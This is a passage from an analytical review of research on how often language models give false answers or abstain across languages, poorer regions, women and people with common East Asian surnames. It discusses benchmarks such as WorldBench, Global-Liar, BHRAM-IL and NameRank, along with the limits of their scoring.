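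However, the choice of facts probably favored English, because the researchers took them from an existing English dataset. Irion County, for example, is in Texas, and hardly anyone writes about it in Bengali. The results don't show how the models would do on a district of Bangladesh that Bengali texts describe in detail. The researchers also told the models to give only a brief answer and counted any reply that didn't match the expected one as a hallucination, so the drop doesn't separate invented answers from refusals.

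On the questions about capitals, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model was much less certain in Urdu than in English, with its probabilities spread far more widely across possible next tokens. This suggests that the models had some basis for declining to answer, and a developer could in principle train the model to abstain when it is this uncertain.

Some apparent factual errors are answers in the wrong language. In *BHRAM-IL* (2025), Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues tested 14 open models in Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia and English, mostly with translations of the same questions. Depending on the model and the prompt, 16 to 47% of replies were in a language other than the one requested. The average score rose from 0.23 to 0.385 when the team accepted other languages and small differences in wording, instead of requiring a close match in the right language. A correct answer in English isn't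 a confabulation, though it may be useless to someone who can't read English.

### Biographies of national leaders

*Multi-FAct*, an early study by Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024), found that the amount of text in a language was a poor guide to accuracy. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write biographies, in nine languages, of the people who led each country in 2015. Software translated the biographies into English, split them into single claims and checked the claims against English Wikipedia.

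Wikipedia supported about 62% of GPT-4's claims in both English and Swahili, but only 49% in Chinese and Korean, which have far more text online than Swahili. The Bengali figure rose from 12% with GPT-3.5 to 58% with GPT-4, not far below English. The gap between two languages can therefore shrink greatly from one model to the next, and results for old models may not hold for current ones.

A biography can have a high share of supported claims and still be uninformative. GPT-4's Bengali biographies were shorter and contained fewer facts than the English ones. The scoring also gives "attended a renowned university" the same credit as naming the university. Vague writing could have raised the scores in Swahili and Bengali, just as it could have lowered the error rate in Sindhi.

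### NameRank in Chinese

In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi repeated their name-recognition test with the prompt translated into Chinese, using 240 of the original names and all 36 models. No group's NameRank, the share of models that recognized a name, changed by more than 0.04.

The biggest changes were small drops for Western writers, filmmakers and politicians, with only five names in each group. Chinese prompts changed scores for Chinese medalists in mathematics, physics and informatics by 0.006 or less, even though Chinese texts presumably mention these medalists more often than English ones do. An earlier scoring method showed a sizable gain for Chinese names, but it rewarded answers for covering more details, and Chinese prompts drew longer answers. The gain disappeared once the judge checked only whether the model knew one specific fact.

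Li and Shi conclude that the facts a model can give about a person do not depend on the language of the question. Their result supports this for Chinese, one of the best-documented languages in the world, but the conclusion doesn't extend to every language. Datta and colleagues found that models often failed in Bengali and Urdu on facts they could give in English. The tasks also differ, because a model passes the NameRank test by giving any one specific fact, while a question about a capital has only one right answer.

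Scores also had little room to fall, because about two thirds of the 240 names came from groups with a NameRank below 0.09 in English. Since "unknown" and an invented biography both score zero, a model could answer "unknown" in English and invent a biography in Chinese without changing its score. The repeat therefore provides no evidence about whether confabulation depends on the language.

### Local subjects

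Fewer studies have tested the second claim directly. Terdalkar and colleagues asked both general questions and questions about India in all five languages, which helps separate the effect of subject from the effect of language. The questions about India were slightly harder for the models, which mishandled spellings, translated names inconsistently and invented local facts. Inconsistent names are partly a language problem, so even this comparison doesn't isolate what the models knew.

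*HalluScore* (2026) tested 17 models on 827 Arabic questions. Human readers checked the answers, which avoids the problem of an unreliable detector. GPT-5 and Claude hallucinated less often than the other models, which remained prone to hallucinating on questions about culturally specific knowledge and questions with false assumptions. But the test is only in Arabic, so it can't show whether the same cultural questions would be easier in English.

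Together these results give the second claim some support, but less than translated questions give the first. The two effects can also reinforce each other. When someone asks in Odia about a local official, the model may have learned little about the official and may also have trouble retrieving that information in Odia.

### Whether models decline less often in some languages

A model that gets fewer answers right in a language will confabulate more in it unless it also declines more often. *BHRAM-IL* provides the closest evidence from South Asian languages. Some of its questions rest on a mistake, such as "Who is the Prime Minister of Gujarat?" (Gujarat is an Indian state, and states have chief ministers), and models had to reject them as invalid. The models scored 0.57 on these questions in English and about 0.38 in the four Indian languages. Some of that gap may come from models correctly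 rejecting a question but doing so in the wrong language. Still, the gap suggests that these models were more willing to go along with a false assumption in an Indian language. They are open models from 2025 or earlier, well behind the current leaders.

*Jais 3* (2026), the developers' own report on a family of models built mainly for Arabic, includes a test of short factual questions in Arabic and English that counts abstentions separately. When allowed to reason at length, all six Jais 3 models usually declined the questions they couldn't answer correctly, in both languages. Two of the three leading models used for comparison guessed on almost every such question. A model's tendency to decline can therefore hold across two languages, and in this test it differed greatly between models. Arabic, however, has far more digital text than most of the languages that raise concern.

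A brief search in December 2026 found no 2026 test of the leading models in African or South Asian languages that counts abstentions separately from false answers. It also found none in Indigenous languages, but the search did not target those languages specifically.

Published results for African languages mostly report accuracy. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compiles scores on seven tasks. GPT-4.1 averaged 81 in English and 67 across 14 African languages. On the general-knowledge questions, it scored 71 in English and 60 in the African languages. These languages also have very little training text. All African languages together make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large public collection of non-English web text.

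GPT-4.1 gave fewer right answers in African languages, but the scores don't show whether a speaker of Hausa or Wolof would get a false answer or no answer instead. As in OpenAI's Māori example, a better command of a language can make it harder for a model to determine when to decline. If developers improve a model's Hausa without also training it to decline in Hausa, its false answers could become more common, or at least more convincing.

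## Errors about poorer countries and regions, with and without web search

Researchers can rule out the effect of language by asking every question in English and changing only the country. Most such studies find that models give fewer correct answers about poorer countries. Fewer show whether the remaining answers are false statements or refusals. Results also differ on whether web search closes the gap.

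### The same statistics for about 200 countries

In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 statistics about each country, such as population, unemployment rate and carbon dioxide emissions per person. The World Bank publishes these figures for nearly every country, so the team had 2,225 questions with known answers. They measured error as the difference between the model's number and the World Bank's, divided by the larger of the two, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

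The average error was 0.346 for high-income countries and 0.480 for low-income ones. By region, it was lowest for North America (0.316) and highest for Sub-Saharan Africa (0.461). The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the largest errors were all low-income. Naming a source did not indicate accuracy, as the average error was 0.465 in 650 replies that mentioned the World Bank.

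Some of this gap may come from the way the team measured error. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the model answers 0.2, the error is 0.5. If a country emits 10 tonnes and the model answers 10.1, the error is 0.01, although both answers are off by the same amount. Emissions were among the statistics with the largest gaps between countries. Other figures, such as the share of people with electricity, are easier to guess for rich countries, where nearly everyone has it.

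A different scoring rule can reverse the result. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) reports fabrication rates of 77 to 79% for questions about the Global North (loosely, the world's richer countries) and 65 to 69% for the Global South. For instance, a rule that accepts any answer within a fixed distance of the truth would favor countries with small figures, while *WorldBench*'s measure penalizes them.

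National income doesn't fully predict how regions rank by accuracy either. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests recall of lists of facts from Wikipedia, models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian subjects, but most did better on South American subjects than on European ones. About 78% of the questions concern North America, so the scores for other regions are based on far fewer questions.

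### Fact-checking statements from six regions

Another way to test a model is to give it a statement from the news and ask whether it is true. *Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024) uses 600 statements, 100 from each of six regions. Half are true statements from leading newspapers in the region, and half are false claims that the news agency AFP had debunked. The paper groups Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South, and North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific as the Global North, although Asia-Pacific includes poorer countries.

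Four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged 79.3% accuracy for the North and 65.3% for the South on the 300 statements from before the models' training cutoff. The models could also answer "unclear," which counted as wrong.

The same five researchers extended the test a year later. Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, gave 600 statements from 2017 to 2023 to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. They used three set-ups:

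- The model saw only the statement.
- The model worked as an agent that could look up Wikipedia articles by name. It could not search the rest of the web.
- The model received the statement with the news article or fact-check it came from.

| Average accuracy of the three models | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement alone | 85.2% | 69.4% | 15.8 |
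| With access to Wikipedia | 64.6% | 43.1% | 21.4 |
| With the source article supplied | 99.4% | 98.1% | 1.3 |

The paper's headline figure, 29.5% higher accuracy for the Global North, is a relative difference. Dividing the North's accuracy by the South's for each model in each set-up, then averaging the nine results, gives 1.295. The average gap is about 13 percentage points.

The relative gap grows when accuracy falls, even if the gap in points stays the same. GPT-4o's gap was 19 points both with and without Wikipedia, but its relative gap rose from 35% to 82% because its accuracy fell. Most of the widening in points came from Claude, whose gap rose from 14 to 29. Llama's gap rose from 14 to 16, mainly because its accuracy on African statements fell from 67% to 58%.

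### Wrong verdicts and unclear ones

Coelho and colleagues also counted "unclear" as wrong, which changes what the Wikipedia result means. Their published counts allow the two to be separated:

| Verdicts on 600 statements, alone → with Wikipedia | Right | Wrong | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 390 → 197 | 26 → 7 | 184 → 396 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 509 → 291 | 42 → 24 | 49 → 285 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 493 → 481 | 100 → 95 | 7 → 24 |

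All three models gave fewer wrong verdicts when they had access to Wikipedia, but their accuracy fell because they declined to judge many more statements, including many they had judged correctly from memory.

With Wikipedia, GPT-4o and Claude gave fewer right verdicts on statements from the South mostly because they gave more unclear ones. The counts don't separate wrong and unclear verdicts by region, but the totals limit how much of the gap wrong verdicts could explain. GPT-4o failed to give the right verdict on 230 statements from the South and 173 from the North, a difference of 57. It gave only seven wrong verdicts in total, so unclear ones must account for at least 50 of the 57. By the same reasoning, they account for at least 63 of Claude's difference of 87.

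Llama, by contrast, rarely abstained. Judging from memory, it failed on 74 of the 300 southern statements and 33 of the 300 northern ones. Only seven of its verdicts were unclear, so it gave wrong verdicts on at least 67 southern statements and at most 33 northern ones. Most of its wrong verdicts accepted a false claim as true. A model that seldom declines to answer can therefore make at least twice as many errors per question about the South as about the North.

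Other studies find that models differ in how they handle places they know little about. Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024), in *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, asked five models for travel recommendations for thousands of towns in 190 countries. For poorer countries, GPT-4 and Mixtral were more likely to reply that they didn't know the place or that it wasn't known for tourism. The Llama 3 models did not regularly decline to answer. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026) reports more refusals about the Global South from the small model Llama 3 8B, but did not check whether the model's factual answers were true.

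Bhagat and colleagues also counted how often each country's name appears in the Pile, an open collection of training text. Models gave more distinctive recommendations for countries with more mentions (correlations of 0.45 to 0.53). But the number of mentions had almost no correlation with how often GPT-4 and Mixtral declined to give recommendations. A country's rarity in training text therefore helps explain generic recommendations, but not these two models' refusals.

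### Fabricated references about lower-income countries

*Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication* (Kim, Kipchumba and Min, 2025) reports that models fabricate more than 80% of references when a prompt concerns a lower-income country. Naser repeats this figure but mistakenly credits a 2024 paper by Mugaanyi and colleagues. The sample Naser describes matches the 3,451 references in the 2025 paper.

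Kim, Kipchumba and Min asked four models for 20 journal articles at a time on how people in a given country seek, use or share information. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3, all now far behind the leading models. Each reference had to include a DOI, a permanent code that identifies a publication. They looked up each DOI in Crossref, a large DOI registry, and counted the reference as hallucinated if the lookup failed.

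The "lower-income" group consisted of India, Kenya and Bangladesh, which the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income. The study included no low-income country. Its comparison groups were two upper-middle-income countries (China and Brazil) and five high-income ones (the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, South Korea and Australia).

Even for high-income countries, more than half of the codes failed on each of the five topics. The gap between high-income and lower-middle-income countries ranged from 13 to about 30 percentage points, depending on the topic. The choice of model mattered slightly more than a country's income level.

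An invalid DOI also doesn't prove that a paper is invented. Kim, Kipchumba and Min cite an audit of a Kenyan eye-health journal in which 45% of references had no DOI. If a model has to supply a DOI for a real paper that has none, it can only make one up, and the test then counts the reference as hallucinated. This would happen more often for countries whose journals rarely register DOIs. But the researchers did not check whether valid DOIs belonged to the papers named, so the true rate of faulty references could be higher in every group.

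As in the authorship tests, the prompts required the models to answer even when they had no answer. The study is evidence of a gap between three lower-middle-income countries and richer ones on one subject, but it doesn't show that models invent 80% of papers about poor countries.

### When web search closes the gap

The most encouraging result comes from *WorldBench*, in which Moayeri and colleagues tested Cohere's Command model with and without web search. Search cut the model's average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and reduced the gap between the income groups with the highest and lowest error from 0.15 to 0.02. However, only one of the 20 models had search, and the task suits search unusually well because the World Bank publishes the same statistics, in English and in the same format, for rich and poor countries.

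Other evidence on retrieval is less favorable. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) describes a geographic gap on questions about public companies, which retrieval failed to remove. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) cites a study in which Google search improved Gemini's accuracy by a small but significant amount.

In Coelho and colleagues' tests, giving models the right article almost eliminated the accuracy gap, but letting them search Wikipedia for evidence did not. This suggests that retrieval can equalize accuracy if it finds a page that answers the question, which it can fail to do in several ways.

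A model with access to search may not use it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a test that Wired magazine ran after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Some major AI platforms gave wildly inaccurate answers, although such tools can look up current news. A model is perhaps most likely to skip the search when a name or event seems familiar enough for it to answer from memory.

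Sometimes no suitable page exists. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that Wikipedia articles about particular places are concentrated in North America and Western Europe, and that much of Africa has few. Even a detailed article may not address the claim. In one of Coelho and colleagues' examples, the agent checked the claim that Boris Johnson and Mike Pompeo supported Biafra's secession from Nigeria by reading sections of the articles on both politicians and on Biafra. An encyclopedia rarely records that a politician did not say something, so a false rumor can be hard to disprove this way.

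Search results may also omit a page that exists. *Web search in Latin America* found that language models draw on less local and less diverse news than search engines do. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial chatbots with search over two weeks in February 2026. They used 2,100 questions drawn from same-day reports by six regional BBC services, including the Arabic, Hindi and Turkish services and one for French-speaking Africa. According to the newsletter article *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, the chatbots were generally accurate, especially in English, and were weakest at finding the relevant report. The services differ in both region and language, so a lower score on one service's questions could be due to either.

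A search can also return pages about the wrong person. Suppose a user asks about a teacher in Dhaka, and the only detailed results are about a convicted fraudster with the same name. A model that combines them will produce a false accusation with a real link beside it. AI search summaries have already led to court cases. Obscure people are more exposed to this error because there may be no page about the right person. Shared place names cause the same problem, and were part of the reason Bhagat and colleagues gave up checking how close the recommended sites were to each town.

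Finally, a model may misread a page that does answer the question. This was rare for short English claims when Coelho and colleagues supplied the articles, with all three models scoring 97% or more in every region. The risk is more serious in languages that models handle badly.

### Retrieval and fact-checking in African languages

*AfrIFact* tests the steps of a search separately. It contains more than 18,000 claims about health, local culture and news, in ten African languages and English. For each claim, a system has to find the right document, pick out the relevant sentences, and decide whether they support the claim, refute it or do neither.

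The health claims are the most useful for comparing languages, because human translators produced the same claims and documents in every language. The researchers scored retrieval from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to systems that placed relevant documents nearer the top of ten results. The best system for African languages averaged 0.22 in those languages and 0.30 in English when it searched documents in all 11 languages.

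The main weakness was retrieval across languages. Every health document existed in all 11 languages, so a good system should have returned the other versions as well as the one in the query's language. When the researchers counted those versions as relevant, scores fell by roughly 50 to 70% for both English and African-language queries. An English search about a Nigerian official could therefore fail to find the only informative page if it is in Hausa, and a Hausa search could fail to find one in English.

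Picking out the right sentences from a health document was also much harder in African languages. The best scores were 0.79 in English and 0.41 on average in the African languages. On culture and news, Shona reached 0.80 and English 0.76, but those claims differ between languages and so may differ in difficulty. In African languages, simple keyword matching did better on average than any of the more elaborate systems on culture and news, though not on health. Larger versions of the elaborate systems did little better in either area.

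The fact-checking results are harder to interpret. Many open models were right about a third of the time in African languages, which is no better than guessing among three labels. But one of them, AfriqueQwen-14B, also scored 33% on the English health claims, so its failure wasn't specific to African languages. Showing it three solved examples raised its accuracy from 34% to 77%, which suggests its main problem was understanding the task.

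All the models received the relevant document, and in some runs they were also shown which sentences settled the claim. Showing them these key sentences made little consistent difference, perhaps because the models relied on what they had already learned. Training can make the key sentences more useful. After training on about 2,300 claims, AfriqueQwen-14B averaged 47% accuracy on health claims in African languages without them and 60% with them. It reached 66% in Swahili, about the same as in English, but only 45% in Twi and 47% in Wolof. Supplying a better page would therefore help speakers of some African languages much more than others.

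### Whether claims from some regions are harder

Differences between the northern and southern statements in *Global-Liar* could explain part of the regional gap. The southern ones may have been vaguer, or come from newspapers whose reports other sites rarely repeat. In Coelho and colleagues' third set-up, models given the source article judged southern statements almost as well as northern ones, which counts against the idea that the southern ones were harder to understand. But evidence about the southern statements may still have been harder to find, or less common in the training text.

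The way researchers collected the statements could produce such differences. All the false claims came from AFP, but the true ones came from different newspapers in each region. A sentence from a leading American paper probably appears on many more websites than one from a leading Kenyan paper, so a model may recognize it more easily. That would be an effect of rarity, but it would be little evidence of how well models know the two countries in general.

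A statement's region label can also fail to match its subject. The dataset files the claim about Biafra under Europe, presumably because it names Boris Johnson, although checking it requires some knowledge of Nigerian politics. If many statements are like this, the comparison doesn't cleanly separate facts about the North from facts about the South.

Using one template for every country removes some of these problems. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), researchers inserted names from each country into the same 440 prompts, in eight languages, and found that Llama 3.3 70B produced more misinformation about less developed countries. The prompts asked for false stories, so the result reflects how often the model complied rather than how often it confabulated, but the design would work for factual questions too. *WorldBench* already uses the same questions for every country, though it doesn't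 control for how easy the answers are to guess.

A fair comparison would need to match several more things:

- The number of documents that state each fact, counted in an open training corpus.
- The age of the facts, the kind of source and the range of plausible answers.
- The language of the question, and whether a page that answers it exists online in that language.
- The freedom to decline, with right answers, false answers and abstentions counted separately.

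None of these studies matches all four. If the gap disappeared once the number of documents was equal, rarity would be enough to explain it. If it remained, researchers would need to look for another cause, such as unreliable source material or a model's greater tendency to guess about some countries. They could then run the same questions with and without search, and record which pages the model opened, to learn whether it had failed to find the evidence or failed to use it.

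## Errors about women and ethnic minorities, and whether rarity explains them

The usual argument is that models make more errors about women and ethnic minorities because less text exists about members of these groups, and models make more errors about people with less text about them. If both premises hold, models will make more errors about these groups even if nothing in a model responds to gender or ethnicity itself. The overall gap is the difference in error rates between groups, without adjusting for how much text exists about their members.

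A stronger claim is that models still make more errors about a woman than about a man even when the same amount of text exists about both.

The argument works for the share of questions that a model fails to answer correctly, but less well for the share that it answers falsely. A cautious model declines most questions about names absent from its training data, so it may give fewer false answers per question about a very obscure minority than about the majority.

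### What adjusting for documentation can test

Suppose half the men and a fifth of the women in a population are well documented. Suppose also that a model gives false answers to 10% of questions about well-documented men and 40% of questions about little-documented men.

| | Well documented | Little documented | Overall errors per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% of men, 10% errors | 50% of men, 40% errors | 25% |
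| Women, no remaining gap | 20% of women, 10% errors | 80% of women, 40% errors | 34% |
| Women, with a remaining gap | 20% of women, 12% errors | 80% of women, 45% errors | 38.4% |

The overall gap is the sum of two parts:

overall gap = Σ (*w* − *m*) × *M* + Σ *w* × (*W* − *M*)

Here *w* and *m* are the shares of women and men at each level of documentation, *W* and *M* are the error rates about them at that level, and Σ is the sum over the levels. In the last row of the table, differences in documentation account for 9 points, and the remaining gap is 4.4 points.

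Adjusting for documentation means comparing equally documented women and men, which removes the part of the gap that comes from differences in documentation. If the adjusted difference is zero, no other gap remains, but this can't refute the claim that models make more errors about women, because the adjustment removes the difference that the argument gives as the cause. In the second row, a question about a randomly chosen woman still produces a false answer 34% of the time, compared with 25% for a man. To refute the claim, researchers would need to find no unadjusted difference between representative samples of women and men.

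Adjusting for rarity can also leave a gap between groups that is actually due to rarity. Researchers usually have to match people on a proxy for rarity, such as citations. If women with 1,000 citations appear in less text than men with 1,000 citations, some of the effect of rarity will look like an effect of gender.

### Gaps in Wikipedia and Wikidata

The best evidence for the first premise compares equally notable people. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) reviews two decades of research on Wikipedia and reports that women and people of color are systematically less likely to have an article than similarly notable white men, though it doesn't give the size of the difference. It also describes a 2008 survey in which more than 80% of Wikipedia's editors were men. Later surveys with better samples produced different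 estimates, but none overturned the conclusion that most editors are men.

*Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers on gaps in Wikidata. Women account for less than 22% of its entries, presumably counting only entries about people. White people account for 37% of the entries about people, but 84% of the scientists and 71% of the engineers. Western artists have about four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and Western artworks have nine times as many as non-Western ones.

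The 22% figure shows that few women have an entry, but those who do may be as well documented as men with entries. One study in the review found that entries about men and women were of similar quality. Entries about non-Western artists, by contrast, contain less information. A test limited to people with entries could therefore find the documentation gap for non-Western artists but miss the one for women.

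Some of the gender gap in Wikipedia's coverage comes from history. Among people born before the 19th century, Wikipedia has very few articles about women relative to men. The ratio rises for later births, and one forecast in the review predicts parity for people born in 2034. Another study found that Wikidata reflects the real-world gender balance, whereas Wikipedia exaggerates the imbalance. Models have less text about women to learn from whether editors ignored women's careers or universities prevented women from having them.

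Hill and Shaw's finding also creates a problem for tests that draw their subjects from Wikipedia. If a woman has to be more notable than a man to get an article, the women with articles will be more notable on average than the men. A model may then make no more errors about those women than about the men, even if it makes more errors about women in general.

### Prize winners, actors and founders

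An early direct test shows how much the result depends on which women a study includes. In *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name the winners of each Nobel Prize by subject and year, the winners of the Oscars for best actor and best actress, and the founders of each company on a *Forbes* list of start-ups. They asked every question five times at each of three levels of randomness. The table gives the share of people the models failed to name at the lowest level of randomness.

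| | GPT-3.5, women | GPT-3.5, men | GPT-4, women | GPT-4, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar winners | 37.5% | 29.2% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Nobel laureates | 24.1% | 35.2% | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| Company founders | 94.0% | 95.0% | 60.9% | 65.8% |

GPT-3.5 missed more actresses than actors, but fewer female Nobel laureates than male ones. Both differences were smaller for GPT-4, and the one between actresses and actors was no longer statistically significant. GPT-3.5 missed nearly all the founders, while GPT-4 missed significantly fewer female founders than male ones.

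The Oscar and Nobel results fit the idea that documentation matters more than gender. Female Nobel laureates had on average 260% more Google results than male ones, and actresses had 17% fewer than actors. But women make up only about 5% of the laureates, so a few very famous ones, such as Marie Curie, could account for much of that average. Rhue and colleagues also compared whole groups rather than matching individual women and men with similar numbers of results, so they couldn't test whether a gender gap remains when documentation is similar.

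The comparison of founders is one of the few that separate false answers from abstentions. GPT-4 invented founders more often when the real founder was a woman and declined to answer more often when the real founder was a man. Counting both kinds of failure, it failed less often on women, so false answers must have made up a larger share of its failures for women. Total failures alone would have suggested that GPT-4 did better on women.

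GPT-4 was probably not reacting to the founders' gender directly, because the prompt gave the company and its industry but not the founder's name. Women may have more often founded companies in industries where the model could easily produce a plausible name. The researchers inferred the founders' gender from their first names, and both models are long obsolete.

### Who receives false credit

These questions asked for a person's name. When a model names someone else instead of a little-known founder, its false claim is about the person it named, who is often better known. In physics, for example, the only woman among GPT-4's false answers was Marie Curie. Such errors deny obscure women credit without making false claims about them.

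Invented references show the same pattern on a much larger scale. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Some references matched no known publication even before chatbots existed, because of misprints and gaps in the databases, so the team estimated how many were invented from the increase over that earlier rate. They then looked at the names on the invented references in one large collection of preprints (papers posted before peer review).

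When names on the invented references matched real scholars, those scholars had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than the scholars named on comparable real references. The share of male names was also 6.4 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 7.6%, which implies that about 91% of the names on the invented references were male, compared with about 84% on the real ones. Zhao and colleagues call the gender result suggestive.

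By this count, models make more false statements about prominent men, because each invented reference credits its supposed author with a paper that doesn't exist. This doesn't contradict the argument from documentation, which concerns questions that name a person and ask for facts about her. But a rate of false statements "about men" or "about women" is hard to interpret without knowing whether the question named the person or the model supplied the name.

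Zhong and colleagues found no similar skew by ethnicity in the authorship test, where the invented names had roughly the same ethnic mix as names in the literature.

### Recognition of women in computer science

The closest evidence on questions that name the person comes from NameRank, the share of 36 models that recognize a name. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi compared men and women within several professions, using software that guesses gender from first names.

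| | Men | Women | Men's NameRank minus women's | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science faculty | 252 | 77 | 0.085 | 0.004 |
| Working researchers | 330 | 63 | 0.025 | 0.48 |
| Researchers from Li's earlier test | 60 | 22 | 0.055 | 0.33 |
| Writers | 62 | 80 | 0.015 | 0.38 |
| Actors | 38 | 67 | 0.21 | below 0.001 |
| Athletes | 65 | 31 | 0.27 | below 0.001 |

(The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the true difference were zero.)

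On average, about three more of the 36 models recognized a male computer science professor than a female one. The other two differences among researchers also favored men, but they were smaller and could easily be chance. Li and Shi don't treat the large gaps among actors and athletes as bias, because the men in those samples were more famous than the women. This is a reason to doubt that a gap would remain between equally famous men and women, but differences in fame can still produce an overall gap.

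The comparison among faculty has a similar limitation. It doesn't match men and women on citations, seniority or field, so it measures an overall gap in one profession. Field could matter a good deal. In Li's earlier test, models recognized 57% of researchers in information retrieval and 26% in human-computer interaction, although both groups averaged more than 10,000 citations. Each group had only seven researchers. But if women are more common in the less recognized fields, the difference between fields would produce a gender gap on its own.

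Name origin is another possible cause. The software works mainly for Western first names and can't classify most Chinese and Korean names written in Latin letters, so Li and Shi left out people with those names. If East Asian names that models rarely recognize were more common among the remaining women than among the remaining men, that difference would account for part of the gap.

A higher share of East Asian names among the women probably can't explain the whole gap of 0.085. Suppose models recognized Western names 60% of the time and East Asian names 30% of the time, regardless of gender. The share of East Asian names would then have to be 28 percentage points higher among the women than among the men to produce that gap. A difference that large seems unlikely because the software had already removed most East Asian names from the sample. A smaller difference could still explain part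 of the gap.

### Researchers with common East Asian surnames

After adjusting for how well documented people are, the largest remaining difference is related to their names. Li studied 345 computer scientists and found that, controlling for citations, models recognized 22.6% of those with common East Asian surnames and 44.6% of those with uniquely spelled names.

This apparent remaining gap may not be due to ethnicity, because the two groups also differ in how common their names are. The first consists of names that many people share, including two-character Chinese names and names with a single initial in place of the given name, while the second consists of names that hardly anyone shares. Separating the effect of ethnicity from that of name commonness would also require data on East Asian researchers with rare names and Western researchers with common ones.

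One example Li gives of the latter is Eric Mitchell, who led the work on DPO, a widely used method for training models, and has about 15,000 citations. Only 57% of models recognized him. Web searches for his name mostly return a film director and other unrelated people. His score is close to the average for researchers with more than 10,000 citations, and is low only compared with researchers who have a very popular software tool or their own Wikipedia page. Models recognized those researchers at least 86% of the time.

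The adjustment for citations may exaggerate the gap. Citation databases sometimes merge people with the same name, which gives a researcher credit for a namesake's work. Li audited 20 computer systems researchers more closely, all of whom had many citations but were recognized by few models. Most of their citation counts included work by namesakes in chemistry, atmospheric science or medicine. One had 46,000 recorded citations and a recognition rate of 6%. Such a researcher seems badly under-recognized compared with someone who really has 46,000 citations. Since common names lead to more mergers, the true loss of recognition may be less than twofold.

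Recognition also varies with where researchers work. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, computer science faculty in the United States had an average NameRank of 0.64, compared with 0.33 in China and 0.26 in India. Even among faculty with similar citation counts, models recognized those at MIT and Berkeley more often than those at UC San Diego and UC Irvine. Li and Shi suggest that newsletters, podcasts and tutorials in English spread some researchers' names more widely than their papers do.

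### From recognition to false claims

The less often a model declines to answer about people it doesn't recognize, the more a gap in recognition adds to its false claims. On the hardest questions in Li's test, small Gemma models gave false answers to 89 to 97% of those they didn't answer correctly, while Claude models averaged 11%.

Suppose a model that doesn't recognize a researcher invents an answer equally often for both groups of surnames. If it does so 95% of the time, it would give false answers about 74% of researchers with common East Asian surnames and 53% of those with unique names. At a rate of 11%, the figures would be about 9% and 6%. By the same calculation, the gender gap in false answers about computer science faculty would be 8 percentage points at the 95% rate and 1 point at the 11% rate. Developers can therefore make these gaps much smaller by training a model to decline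 when it doesn't recognize someone, without teaching it anything new about the people.

This calculation may underestimate the problem for people with common names, because a model may be less likely to decline to answer when a name seems familiar.

### When two people share a name

Shared names can cause a model to attribute one person's facts to another. A model trained on documents about several people called Wei Zhang associates that name with all their jobs, papers and cities. When a user asks about one of them, the model can pick out the right facts if the question includes enough detail and the model has learned enough about that person. But if most of what it learned concerns a better-known Wei Zhang, his facts may be the most likely continuation.

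Writing names in Latin letters makes models more likely to confuse people from some groups, because different names can end up with the same spelling. The Chinese surnames 张 and 章, for example, both become "Zhang". In Korea and Vietnam, very large numbers of people also share a few surnames. But confusion between people with the same name doesn't depend on ethnicity, and it should also affect people named John Smith.

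Such an answer can be harder to catch than a wholly invented one, because each fact in it may be true of somebody. A user who searches for the name and one of the facts will find a page that seems to confirm the answer.

Neither test measures how often such swaps happen. NameRank scores a biography of the wrong person the same as "unknown", and its prompts include identifying details that many users would leave out. Li removed questions about researchers whose names were likely to be confused with other people's before calculating the main scores. That makes sense for a test of how much a model has learned, but it leaves out the people most exposed to this error.

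A fair test would use common and rare names from several ethnic groups, with the same number of documents about each person rather than about each name. If models made more errors about people with common names in every group, ambiguous names would explain the gap better than ethnicity.

### Surnames in citations, and the identity of the user

Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, showed models true and false claims with a citation and varied the cited author's surname. The surname's region of origin made little difference in the three small models tested on the full set of prompts, where error rates differed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points across seven world regions. By comparison, adding a fabricated citation to a true claim raised errors by 3 to 22 points across the seven models in the study. The prompts didn't ask about the cited authors, so the surname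 comparison provides no evidence on how accurately models describe people from those regions.

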